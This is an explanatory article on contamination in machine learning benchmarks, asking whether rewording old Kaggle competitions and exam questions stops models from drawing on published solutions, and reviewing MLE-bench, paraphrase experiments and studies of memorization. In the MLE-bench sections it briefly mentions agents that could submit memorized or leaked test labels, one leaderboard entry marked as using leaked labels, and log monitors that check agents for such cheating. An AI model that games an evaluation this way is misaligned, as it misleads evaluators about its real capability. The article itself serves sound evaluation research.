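# Disguising Known Machine Learning Problems to Hide Their Public Solutions

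## What a public solution is and what a disguise is meant to block

Disguising a machine learning problem means changing its wording, data, code or notation so that an AI system under test cannot draw on solutions that people have already published. Some researchers call this obfuscation. They do it because the most convenient tests of machine learning skill are old problems, which come with data, a scoring rule and a record of how well humans did, but usually have solutions online too. A high score on such a problem may reflect either skill or an earlier encounter with the solution, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. Researchers have run few experiments on disguised machine learning tasks, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks such as exam questions, code repair and planning puzzles.

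### A finished competition

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Entrants download a training set, in which every example is labeled with its correct answer, and a test set without labels. They build a model and upload its predictions for the test set. Kaggle ranks the entrants on a leaderboard and awards medals to the best. In the Jigsaw Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, which ended in 2018, more than 4,500 teams competed to build a model that detects threats, obscenity, insults and other abuse in comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

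The same competition now serves as a test for AI agents. An agent here is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text and code, connected to tools that let it run programs and read the results. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, call a system an agent if it, rather than a human, selects the next action. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, collected 75 finished Kaggle competitions, including the Jigsaw challenge. They gave agents the description, the data and up to 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor, then graded the predictions against the original human leaderboard.

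Nearly everything an entrant could want for the Jigsaw challenge is public. The organisers released the test labels afterwards, and the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, includes a copy of the data with labels for 63,978 test comments. GitHub's *toxic comments* page lists 22 public repositories, one of which contains trained models and code for all three of Jigsaw's competitions on the subject. The public package *DeepToxic* contains the final-stage code from the 27th-place solution.

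*Kaggle: Learning and Reflection from the Jigsaw Toxic Comment Classification Challenge* (2018), one entrant's retrospective, also summarizes the winners' explanation of how they won. They translated each comment into French, German and Spanish and back into English, trained on the extra versions, and averaged their model's predictions over them at test time. The competition's metric has a maximum of 1 and measures, roughly, how often a model ranks an abusive comment above a harmless one. Using the translations only in training raised a plain model's score from 0.9862 to 0.9867, using them only at test time raised it to 0.9865, and doing both raised it to 0.9874. The retrospective's author finished in the top 1% and missed a gold medal by 0.0002. Anyone who has read the winners' account therefore starts with a trick that can add several times that margin to a single model's score, though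 it may have added less to the large mixtures of models that top teams submitted.

Published advice sometimes conflicts. The retrospective reports that a text-cleaning script of over 400 lines made no difference and that the other top teams found the same. In the fast.ai forum thread *Kaggle NLP Competition*, a gold medallist lists text cleaning among the main ideas in their entry.

### How solutions reach a model

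A language model can already know such material when it is tested because its training data, the text from which it learns, includes much of the public web. Kaggle encourages entrants to publish their solutions as notebooks, documents that mix code with explanation. *Code4ML* (2022) describes how users vote for good notebooks and how the site's records include notebooks' scores. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that the training data for StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, included 580,000 Kaggle notebooks left after filtering 3.6 million. Of the 580,000, 42% included the title and description of the dataset, which puts the name of a problem beside a worked solution to it.

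Some developers train on this material deliberately. In *Jupyter Agents* (2025), Hugging Face turned about two terabytes of Kaggle notebooks into training examples for a data-analysis agent, downloading about five terabytes of the datasets behind them so that the code would run. After training on these examples, a small model's score rose from 53% to 75% on the easier questions of a separate benchmark about card payments. The questions came from outside Kaggle, so the gain looks like ordinary learning from worked examples.

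Contamination occurs when a model scores higher because it saw the problem, its solution or a close equivalent before or during the test. Chan and colleagues' definition also requires that the inflated performance fail to generalize to new problems. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) counts prior access as contamination when it lets a system reach the score by some means other than the capability the score is used to claim.

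The translation trick is hard to classify under either definition. A human professional would carry it from one competition to the next, and it can help on other text problems. Using it is fair in a test of how well an agent does on familiar kinds of task. But if the test is meant to show that the agent can find out by experiment what works on a problem, as research requires, remembering the trick defeats the purpose.

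In *AgentGA*, Tan, Chin and Zhang (2026) ran an agent system on 16 finished Kaggle competitions, where it placed above 71% of the human teams on average. They acknowledge that the underlying model may have seen task descriptions, recipes for constructing input variables or complete solution code during training, but they did not measure how much this exposure contributed to the result.

### Labels, code and method

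A public solution is anything published that solves the original problem. It can be the labels, the code, or the method, meaning the knowledge of which input variables, models and training tricks worked. Each needs a different safeguard.

Labels are the crudest thing to copy. An agent that had memorized the test labels could submit near-perfect predictions without training anything. Chan and colleagues therefore require a separate model to produce the predictions, and they provide a tool that uses a language model to check an agent's logs for violations. Where Kaggle had never released the original test labels, they made a new test set from the published training data, usually a tenth of it, so the new test labels are also in a public file. Memorization is a plausible risk, because they found in early experiments that the base version of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could continue the dataset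 of Kaggle's well-known Titanic competition for several rows when given the first few.

Chan and colleagues check for copied code by comparing each submission with the competition's 50 top notebooks, using a plagiarism detector called Dolos. The detector breaks each program into tokens, its smallest meaningful units, ignoring the names of variables and functions. It then measures how many fingerprints, taken from runs of 23 tokens, two programs share. Any submission above 60% similarity goes to a human reviewer. No medal-winning submission exceeded 60%.

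Neither safeguard stops an agent from reusing the method. An agent that knows the translation trick can write its own code for it and train its own model without breaking any rule or copying any text. Chan and colleagues concede that reuse of high-level strategies is difficult to detect. A disguise would be most valuable at this layer, since evaluators already have workable defences for the other two.

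Evaluators can disguise five parts of a task, and each could plausibly hide something different:

- The description: rewording it and removing names could cut the link to all three layers, if the model needs the name to find them.
- The data: renaming columns or perturbing values could hide memorized labels and break scripts written for the original files.
- The code: rewriting a program while preserving its behaviour (a semantics-preserving transformation) could hide published code.
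- The symbols: replacing every name in a formal problem, which yields an isomorphic problem, could hide answers memorized in the old names.
- The mathematical form: changing variables or rearranging an equation could hide a memorized formula.

Only the first of these has much chance of hiding the method, and only on a condition that may not hold. The methods that worked in the Jigsaw challenge depended on features of the problem: short, misspelled comments, a fairly small training set, and test comments that differed somewhat from the training ones. An agent can observe most of these features even when the files are anonymous. Hiding them would mean changing the problem, which would make comparison with a human leaderboard or an old benchmark score unfair. This argument has a formal version for problems whose structure the disguise leaves unchanged.

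### Recognition, recall and retrieval

Recognition and recall can each occur without the other. Recognition is identifying the known problem behind a disguised one, and recall is producing a known solution from memory, whether or not the model names the source.

Suppose an evaluator removes every name from the Jigsaw task and leaves a table of comments with columns for threats, insults, obscenity and identity attacks. A model might recognize the competition from those columns but not recall that translation into three languages helped, so recognizing it may not raise the model's score. Another model might propose translating the comments and averaging the predictions because its training data contained many notebooks that did so, without being able to say where the idea came from. To the evaluator, this recall looks much like general competence. Asking a model to name the dataset tests only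 recognition, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that the disguise has blocked the solution.

Chan and colleagues tested the connection between exposure and performance differently. For each competition, they took the main page and the five most popular discussion posts, typically written by winners, and computed the average probability that GPT-4o's base model assigned to each token. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text from their training data, so this average serves as a measure of familiarity. They found no correlation between familiarity and GPT-4o's results across competitions, and no significant drop in medals in a companion experiment with rewritten descriptions.

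The missing correlation may not show much, for two reasons. First, familiarity with the wording of a post is an imperfect measure of knowing the method, which a model could also have learned from notebooks. Second, GPT-4o won medals in under 9% of the competitions in the standard setup, and in about 12% when it had 100 hours instead of 24, so it may have been too weak to carry out a winning method even when it knew one. Chan and colleagues make no guarantees about later models, and the agents of 2026 are far more capable.

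An agent with internet access can also look up a solution during the test, which Chan and colleagues forbid. Lookups leave evidence in the agent's log, which contains its searches and the pages it opened, and an evaluator can prevent most of them by switching off the network. Recalling a solution from training data leaves no such evidence, and switching off the network doesn't prevent it. A disguise hinders both lookup and recall by removing the obvious search terms and the cues that accompanied the solution in the training data.

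### Disguises among other remedies

Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by which remedy fails against it, whereas most classifications go by how severe the exposure was or how it might be detected. They list five types in order, and each type after the first persists despite at least the characteristic remedy for the one before.

| Type | What reaches the system | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
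| Direct | The test item itself, in any form | Keeping the item private; removing it from training data |
| Derivative | The source material behind the item | Tracking sources; writing items that combine several of them |
| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks about | Asking about matters still unresolved when training ended |
| Distributional | The pattern that items of this kind share | Altering names and numbers; generating fresh items |
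| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | Isolating and cleaning the test environment; reviewing logs |

A private test written from published medical case reports is open to derivative contamination. Even if nobody leaks the test, a model that has read the reports can still answer from memory.

An old Kaggle competition falls under direct contamination and can no longer be kept private. Disguising it resembles the remedy that Angulo and colleagues give for distributional contamination, where the test item is new but its template is familiar. In that remedy, an evaluator fixes a set of harmless changes in advance, such as renamed entities and different numbers, and reports the scores on the original and changed items side by side. Disguising a known problem applies this technique to a harder case, since the model may have seen the item and its solution as well as the template.

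Angulo and colleagues call contamination direct if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it, even when the training data held only a paraphrase, a translation or a reformatted copy of the test item. Their rule concerns changes to the copy in the training data, but it should also apply when the test item is the one that was reworded. By that standard, a reworded competition is still directly contaminated if the model trained on the original. The disguise can at most reduce how much the model uses what it has already seen, and that effect has to be measured for each disguise and each model.

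Published evaluations seldom give readers enough information to judge contamination. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders apply the scheme to a sample of system cards, benchmark papers and third-party reports. Of the 38 documents in the final count, 5% fully reported their controls for direct contamination and none addressed all five types. The coders often disagreed, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall finding that such reporting is rare.

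The clean alternative to disguising a known problem is to create a new one, and the Jigsaw challenge gives some idea of the work involved. During the competition, it emerged that part of the data had already been public. The organisers collected and labelled a new test set and extended the competition by a month, but the new comments followed a slightly different distribution from the training data. Rewriting a page of instructions takes much less work, and Chan and colleagues chose to disguise the description.

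## Rewriting the description of a Kaggle competition

If an agent wins medals by matching a familiar competition to a memorized solution, it should win fewer when the competition is disguised. Chan and colleagues tested this by rewriting the descriptions of all 75 competitions by hand. They removed every mention of Kaggle and the competition's name, and cut everything an entrant did not strictly need. They then ran GPT-4o ten times on each rewritten competition with AIDE, an agent program built for Kaggle problems that has the model write solutions, test them and build on the most promising ones. GPT-4o won a medal in 8.4% of its attempts with the rewritten descriptions, compared with 8.5% with the originals.

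This appears to be the most direct test of a disguise on machine learning tasks, and the disguise made no apparent difference. What we can conclude from this depends on how much the rewriting hid and how small a change the experiment could have detected.

### What the rewriting removed

Chan and colleagues print both versions of one description, from a 2019 competition to predict the magnetic interaction between two atoms in a molecule (the scalar coupling constant).

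| Part of the description | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Several paragraphs on medical imaging, chemistry and the four universities behind the competition | One sentence naming the quantity to predict and the inputs |
| Metric | Explained in words, with a formula and the best possible score | Explained in words only |
| Submission format | A header and sample rows | The same header and rows |
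| Data files | The name and columns of each file | The same names and columns |
| Dates, prizes and citation | Included | Removed |

The rewrite removes the title, the organisers and the background story, but many details specific to this competition remain. The files still include `mulliken_charges.csv` and `magnetic_shielding_tensors.csv`, the column to predict is `scalar_coupling_constant`, and the sample submission begins with row 2324604. Few other datasets can share that combination. Public notebooks typically load a competition's files by name, so training on them would expose a model to these names alongside working solutions. Chan and colleagues do not mention changing the data for this or any other competition in the experiment.

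An agent also reads text other than the description. AIDE could refer to Kaggle, so Chan and colleagues added an option to hide those references. The benchmark's standard instructions introduce the tasks as an offline version of Kaggle competitions, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to change them too.

The cuts also removed some useful information. The original description warns that the extra chemical data, such as the charges, exist only for the training molecules. The rewritten one omits this warning, so an agent might waste time on a model that needs inputs the test molecules lack. But a shorter description also has less to distract the agent, so the medal rates could be nearly identical because small opposing effects cancelled out.

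### How large an effect could go unnoticed

The medal rate has a standard error of 0.6 points with the original descriptions and 1.0 with the rewritten ones. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.6² + 1.0²), or about 1.17 points. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of about 2.4 points to a gain of about 2.2. A loss of 2.4 points would mean GPT-4o won 28% fewer medals.

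For the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss, the true loss would have had to be about 3.3 points, or nearly two fifths of the medals. The result is good evidence that GPT-4o did not win most of its medals by recognizing the descriptions, but it does little to rule out that GPT-4o won some of them that way.

Medals are also an insensitive measure of a disguise's effect. In a competition with 1,000 or more teams, a bronze medal requires a place in the top 10%. In the main experiment, GPT-4o with AIDE produced a valid submission in only 55% of attempts, and it never won a medal in 11 of 19 problem categories, including object detection and image segmentation. In those categories, a disguise could lower the agent's rank without reducing its medal count. Roughly two thirds of the medals came from the 22 simplest competitions, for which an experienced engineer could write a sensible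 solution in under two hours. In some of these, a standard method may be enough to win a medal, even if the agent has not memorized the winning solutions.

Faults in the benchmark further weaken the comparison. Chan and colleagues list several competitions in which the files available to the agent reveal the answers. In one, the task is to predict which requests for free pizza succeed, and one column can contain the username of the person who gave the pizza. No rewriting of the description would stop an agent from winning a medal through such a fault.

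Average leaderboard position would be a more sensitive measure than medal counts. *MLE-World* (2026), a study of predicting the outcomes of machine learning experiments, uses it for this reason. One agent in the study won gold medals twice as often as another but ranked about ten percentile points lower on average, and most tasks never produced a medal.

### Why the score may not have moved

GPT-4o may have recalled nothing useful in the first place, in which case the disguise had nothing to block. Chan and colleagues lean towards this explanation. They conclude that contamination had a minimal effect on their results, but acknowledge that there may be subtler effects that their experiments would miss.

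Consistent with this, their familiarity test found no correlation between familiarity and the agent's results. The test scored results on a scale from each competition's sample submission to its gold medal threshold, which is a finer measure than medals. But it compared different competitions, and the most discussed ones may also attract the strongest entrants, which could mask a benefit from familiarity. The rewriting experiment avoids this problem because it compares results on the same competitions with the original and rewritten descriptions.

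The checks for plagiarism and cheating also found no confirmed cases. The tool that reads agents' logs flagged 14% of the medal-winning submissions from o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, as possibly written by hand rather than produced by a trained model. Human reviewers found that all of these were false alarms.

Neither check covers reused methods, which later studies have tried to compare directly. *MLE-STAR* (2025) introduced an agent that searches the web for suitable models, and compared its solutions with 25 top discussion posts from seven competitions. A language model judged every solution sufficiently novel. However, it was instructed to base that judgment partly on whether the solution had just been copied and pasted from the post, and an agent can follow a winner's method without copying the text.

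In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) ran agents based on GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, on ten MLE-bench competitions and compared their approaches with 877 to 3,747 public notebooks per competition. A language model rated the agents' approaches as more novel than those of human medal winners, though the agents scored lower. One would not expect this if the agents mostly reproduced published solutions. But the humans were easy to beat on novelty because they submitted their notebooks after the competition ended, when they could read everyone else's.

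Another possibility is that GPT-4o identified the competition from its data. If it recognized the file and column names, rewriting the description hid very little. Further runs with those names changed would have tested this, although a model might still match the values to their public source.

GPT-4o could also have used a published method without knowing which competition it was in. The atom-pair competition shows how this might happen. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent built at Meta won a gold medal in that competition. The agent trained a separate model for each type of interaction because the metric is averaged over types. It then made its models predict the charges in `mulliken_charges.csv` as a second task. The score got worse, but the agent noticed that training had taken only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed, so it trained a larger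 model for longer and won a medal. It eventually won gold by combining this solution with the data preparation from a weaker one.

The rewritten description includes both the metric and the charges file, so the disguise would have left the agent's main cues in place. The agent's log doesn't show whether the agent worked out how to use them or learned this from public solutions.

Knowledge from other competitions can also help an agent, and disguising a competition doesn't remove that knowledge. In *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had one agent extract advice from top human solutions to 148 Kaggle competitions and gave the advice to a second agent working on 12 different ones. They chose the 148 so that their solutions could not have borrowed from the 12. The advice raised the second agent's normalized score by 123.9%. On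 an energy forecasting task, every run with the advice beat the best run without it, even though none of the related competitions involved energy.

The experiment shows that an agent can benefit greatly from published methods without seeing any solution to the competition it is working on. It does not show that models recall this advice unaided, because the agent received it as text. If anything, the size of the gain suggests that the model was not already making full use of what it had learned.

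GPT-4o rarely won anything, so the simplest explanation of its unchanged score is that it remembered little of use. This explanation is also the least likely to hold for stronger agents, which can carry out a complicated method once they remember it.

### Stronger agents

Because their results might not hold for future models, Chan and colleagues suggested adding new competitions regularly to stay ahead of contamination. In slides for a 2025 talk, they wrote that they had not been able to show effects of contamination but that it was "still a worry". They excluded datasets widely used outside Kaggle, such as the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, so the experiment provides little evidence about the datasets that models are likely to know best.

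Agents now win far more medals. As of mid-February 2026, MLEvolve and PiEvolve, which both rely mainly on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, each had a medal rate of 61.3% on the benchmark's leaderboard. Disarray reached 77.8%, but the leaderboard marks it as having used leaked test labels. Orze (2026), an open-source agent framework, won 20 medals in a single run on the 22 simplest competitions. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reached a medal rate of 72% in 24 hours and 77% in 72 hours on a selection of 30 competitions. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports a medal in at least one of three runs on 54 of the 75 competitions, a more generous measure than the average for a single run.

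Much of this improvement could come from better models and, for some agents, much more hardware, rather than from memory. With an earlier version of Gemini, Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agent won medals in 41% of its 24-hour runs on one graphics processor and 58% on eight. Jin and colleagues point out that several agents also search the web or consult collections of advice drawn from competition sites while they work, and that their developers often don't report whether they excluded the competition under test. The leaderboard has paused new submissions partly because of concerns about this. Rewriting the description might make such searches harder, but a score from an agent with these tools cannot show how much its model remembers.

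Developers of recent agents acknowledge the problem. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say it is difficult to separate reasoning from retrieval of solutions seen in training, and that a longer search may simply give the model more chances to recall one. They also suggest sidestepping the question by giving agents the winning solutions and asking them to do better. That would suit a developer who wants the best possible result, but it would not test whether an agent could find the winning solution itself.

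Contamination was also one of three reasons *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) used MLE-Dojo instead of MLE-bench. The change offers limited protection because MLE-Dojo also consists of Kaggle competitions, including some that are in MLE-bench, such as the pizza task.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the rewriting experiment with a stronger model. *ML2B* (2025) is similar in form, with short, handwritten summaries of Kaggle descriptions in 14 languages. But the summaries are meant to be easy for models to process, and the benchmark guards against contamination by including 10 private competitions among its 35.

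Repeating the experiment would be much more informative now than in 2024. MLEvolve's medal rate has a standard error of 1.33 points. If its rate on rewritten descriptions had the same error, the 95% interval would extend about 3.7 points either side of the estimated change. That is 6% of MLEvolve's medals, whereas the GPT-4o experiment could not exclude a loss of 28%. MLEvolve would also win medals in many competitions where GPT-4o won none, so a repeat could detect losses there too.

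The main obstacle to running the competitions with rewritten descriptions is probably cost. One pass through all 75 at 24 hours each takes 1,800 hours on a graphics processor, so three passes would take 5,400 hours, and the language model would cost extra. Two of the competitions have also closed permanently on Kaggle, so anyone without a saved copy of their data would have to leave them out.

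## Whether paraphrasing blocks what a model learned from the original

GPT-4o's medal rate stayed the same when Chan and colleagues rewrote the competition descriptions, but they could not tell whether the disguise had failed or GPT-4o had memorized nothing useful. A controlled experiment can separate these explanations by training a model on problems it has not seen before, then testing it on disguised versions. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with exam questions. These are much simpler than machine learning tasks, but the experimenters knew what the models had trained on.

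### Training a clean model on the questions

Sun and colleagues used five sets of questions. Four cover grade-school science (ARC-Challenge), general and professional knowledge (MMLU), common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) and grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K). The fifth, RepliQA, contains questions about documents that describe invented people and places.

The experimenters needed models that had not trained on the questions, so they screened 14 open models with three tests. The first checks whether a model gives high probability even to the least predictable words of a question. The second checks whether it gives higher probability to the questions in their published order than in other orders, and the third checks whether it can guess a wrong answer option that the experimenters have hidden. Ten models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns), passed every test. All three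 tests look for traces of the published wording, so a model that had trained on paraphrases might still pass. RepliQA needed no screening because it came out only in December 2024 and its facts are fictitious.

The experimenters then contaminated each model in two ways. For mild contamination, they mixed three copies of every question into 20,000 unrelated examples and trained on the mixture for one pass, to imitate a careless developer. For intensive contamination, they trained on the questions alone for three passes, to imitate a dishonest one. Accuracy rose in every case. Under mild contamination, Vicuna-7B gained 30 points on TruthfulQA, while Qwen2.5-32B gained 0.9 points on ARC-Challenge.

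GPT-4o altered the questions using 20 strategies, some taken from earlier research and others new combinations of those. Sixteen preserve the question's meaning, for example by swapping in synonyms, adding typos, translating the question or reordering the answer options. The most extensive of these, MPA, adds a scene-setting passage, changes the question's syntax and vocabulary, paraphrases the options, adds wrong ones and shuffles them all. The other four produce a new question on a related subject. For example, GPT-4o turned a question about the Sun's effect on the oceans into one about the Moon and the tides.

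### Fidelity and contamination resistance

A good disguise should leave a clean model's results alone, and it should also stop a contaminated model from gaining anything. Sun and colleagues measure these two properties question by question. They record each test as a list of ones (right) and zeros (wrong) and compare lists with the normalized Hamming distance, H, which is the share of questions on which two lists differ:

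- Fidelity = 1 − H(clean model on the original questions, clean model on the altered questions)
- Contamination resistance = 1 − H(clean model on the altered questions, contaminated model on the altered questions)

Here is an invented example with five questions.

| Test | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, original questions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
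| Clean model, reworded questions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Contaminated model, reworded questions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Contaminated model, original questions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The clean model's results differ only on question 3, so fidelity is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. On the reworded questions, the contaminated model differs from the clean one only on question 4, so resistance is also 0.8.

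The rewording made question 3 harder, but the model still remembered question 4. These two effects cancelled out, so the contaminated model's accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, exactly the clean score. Comparing accuracies alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the disguise had worked perfectly.

The useful measure of a disguise is how much it raises resistance above the score with no disguise. In the example, that baseline is already 0.6, because training changed the results on questions 4 and 5 only.

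### What rewording gained and what it cost

The table shows the ten models' average scores under mild contamination on two of the five benchmarks. RepliQA has no answer options or entries for new questions.

| Change to the question | MMLU fidelity | MMLU resistance | RepliQA fidelity | RepliQA resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 1.000 | 0.709 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.964 | 0.773 |
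| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.995 | 0.710 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.962 | 0.966 |
| MPA | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.957 | 0.871 |
| New question in the same style | 0.696 | 0.912 | – | – |
| New question that requires analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 | – | – |

Training on the original MMLU questions changed 11.8% of results when the test questions were undisguised, 11.2% when they were reworded with synonyms, and 9.9% when they were reworded with MPA, the heaviest rewording. MPA thus prevented about a sixth of the changes, but it also altered the clean models' results on 31% of the questions. Its improvement is statistically significant on MMLU and some other benchmarks, but none of the 16 meaning-preserving strategies improved resistance significantly on all five benchmarks. Intensive contamination lowered most of the scores but did not much change which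 strategies did best.

New questions gave more protection than rewording, and two of the four strategies for writing them reached a resistance of about 0.97 on MMLU. But all four had a fidelity between 0.655 and 0.696. MPA's fidelity falls in the same range, so by this measure the heaviest rewording changed the test about as much as replacing the questions did.

The 0.97 may also overstate how well the new questions resist contamination. If clean models already answered nearly all of them correctly, contamination could barely raise accuracy, and resistance would be high however much the models had memorized. Fidelity would then equal the clean models' accuracy on the original questions. The two averages are not enough to rule this out.

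Fidelity can be low because the rewriting changes the problem or gives it a wrong answer, or because small models are sensitive to superficial edits. MPA turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong, and GPT-4o supplied wrong answers to some of its new questions. Reordering the options changed the clean models' results on 19% of MMLU questions, and putting an irrelevant web link in front of the question changed them on 5%. Neither edit changes the question's meaning, so the same disguise might reduce fidelity less in a stronger model.

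Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, also argue that rephrasing tends to make a benchmark less useful. They propose publishing questions only as the internal values a model computes from them, in a form that developers could test on but not train on. They call such data contamination-resistant, which is a different property from the one Sun and colleagues measure. This would protect new problems, but not a Kaggle competition whose text is already public.

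### The exception of RepliQA in Chinese

Translating RepliQA into Chinese gives a resistance of 0.966 and a fidelity of 0.962. This appears to achieve what no other disguise does, but the fidelity is almost automatic. Clean models got nearly everything wrong in any language because the prompt that Sun and colleagues describe contains the question but not the document that answers it, and nobody can guess facts about invented people.

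The published results allow a rough check of the models' clean accuracy. Training raised the accuracy of Yi-1.5-34B by 92.9 points, so its clean accuracy can't have exceeded 7.1%. Vicuna-7B kept 65.6% of its originally correct answers after mild contamination and 90.6% after intensive contamination. The simplest fractions that fit are 21/32 and 29/32, which would mean it originally answered 32 of the 1,000 questions correctly, or 3.2%. Similar arithmetic gives about 1% to 5% for most of the other models.

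If a clean model answers 3% of the English questions and 3% of the Chinese ones correctly, its right-or-wrong results on the two sets can differ for at most 6% of questions, so fidelity must be at least 0.94. Unrelated questions that the model also couldn't answer would score just as high. This explains why even MPA, with a fidelity of 0.686 on MMLU, scores 0.957 on RepliQA.

The resistance is more informative, because a contaminated model could have answered many of the translated questions if what it memorized had transferred to other languages. Training changed 29% of results in English but only 3.4% in Chinese, and translating into French was nearly as effective. Unless the language model grader was harsher on non-English answers, translation stopped the models from using what they had memorized. But the translated test was of little use for comparing models, since clean and contaminated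 ones both scored close to zero.

On the other four benchmarks, translation into Chinese left resistance within 0.013 of the baseline under both kinds of contamination. An older experiment also shows that what a model memorizes in one language can carry over to another. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether developers could rely on text-matching filters to keep test questions out of training data. They had a language model rephrase or translate the questions until such a filter no longer caught them. They then trained Llama 2 models on the altered versions and tested them on the originals, which is the reverse of disguising a test.

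The smaller Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 45.3% on MMLU before this training. Training on the original test raised its score to 100%, training on paraphrased questions and options raised it to 82.0%, and training on Chinese translations raised it to 74.3%. The paraphrases produced about two thirds of the possible gain, and the translations just over half. When Yang and colleagues translated the questions but left the options in English, the score reached 91.1%, so the part of a problem left in its original wording can account for much of the gain. On the arithmetic questions of GSM8K, training on paraphrases raised the larger, 13-billion-parameter model's score from 28.7% to 95.3%.

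These models made 16 passes over the MMLU questions, far more than in Sun and colleagues' experiment, which may explain why more of what they memorized carried over between languages. The content probably matters too, because a model already connects the English and Chinese words for an acid or a constitution but has no such connection for an invented person's name.

### Why the gain survives a change of wording

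Yang and colleagues trained models on versions of the entire test, so they had no untouched questions for comparison and could not tell whether the models had memorized particular answers or learned how to handle that kind of question. The difference matters because a disguise changes the wording of particular problems.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They study semantic duplicates, which are training texts that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. Their definition also includes texts that pose a more general problem, if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. They call training on such texts soft contamination.

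They split three benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3, an open model with public training data, on exact or semantic duplicates of one half. Then they tested it on the original items of both halves. MuSR contains long stories, such as murder mysteries, that a program generates from a logical outline. ZebraLogic contains logic-grid puzzles, and MBPP contains short Python exercises. The MuSR duplicates below keep the outline but tell a new story, while the ZebraLogic duplicates are paraphrases.

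| Benchmark | Accuracy before training | After exact duplicates (seen / unseen half) | After semantic duplicates (seen / unseen half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 85.8% / 86.2% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 39.2% / 36.2% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% |

On MuSR, a retold story helped about as much as an exact copy, and the model improved as much on the unseen half of the stories as on the seen half. Memorized answers can't explain the gain on unseen stories, so the model must have learned something about how MuSR problems work. Rewording an individual story would not remove that knowledge. Texts that resembled the MuSR items but were not duplicates barely changed the score.

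Spiesberger and colleagues call such a gain shallow generalization when it extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Olmo 3 stayed at about 28% on a separate set of detective puzzles. This is weak evidence that the learning was shallow, because the model was already close to chance on those puzzles and may have been too weak to show any improvement. Some of the gain may also be ordinary learning from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, whose worked reasoning was included in the training material.

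The results on the other benchmarks are less clear. Semantic duplicates hardly helped on ZebraLogic, and a version that combined paraphrasing, shuffled clues and substituted categories lowered accuracy to about 28%. Olmo 3 had already trained on roughly half of the ZebraLogic test, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. On MBPP, exact copies helped mostly on the items the model had seen, as expected from memorization. Semantic duplicates helped about equally on seen and unseen items and raised the score on HumanEval, a different set of Python exercises, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so their effect looks more like programming practice than contamination.

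Spiesberger and colleagues searched a sample of Olmo 3's training data and found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 76% of problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. A model may therefore have been trained on several wordings of a well-known problem before an evaluator adds another.

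To estimate the effect of realistic exposure, the researchers mixed four semantic duplicates of each seen MuSR item into 10,000 training examples. After ten passes, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen items than models trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model without duplicates got worse during training. This amount of duplication may also be unrealistically high, because the researchers estimated it from MBPP, whose elementary exercises are bound to recur online, whereas MuSR had no duplicates in the data they searched.

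These results suggest that Sun and colleagues' resistance scores combine two effects. When Vicuna-7B gained 37 points on arithmetic after mild contamination, some of the gain may have come from memorizing answers and some from learning to work through such sums. Even a perfect disguise could remove only the gain from memorization. Low resistance on a reworded test therefore doesn't prove that the model recognized the original questions.

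### How much memory depends on the exact words

A model's memory of a particular text does depend on the wording. To measure how much, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, planted 100-token passages and altered copies of them, which they call fuzzy duplicates, in the training data of four small models. They tested how reliably they could tell from a model's probabilities which passages it had trained on, and compared the effect of one fuzzy duplicate with the effect of one exact copy.

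A copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced had 60% to 65% of an exact copy's effect, while paraphrases had much less. In one of the models, paraphrases by Llama-3-8B had 13% of an exact copy's effect, and those by GPT-4o had 34%. GPT-4o's paraphrases shared about 73 of the 100 tokens with the source, compared with 37 for Llama's. Replacing 20 tokens with random ones also left 34% of the effect, even though this damages the meaning. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memory relies mainly on shared tokens, though they caution that larger models may behave differently.

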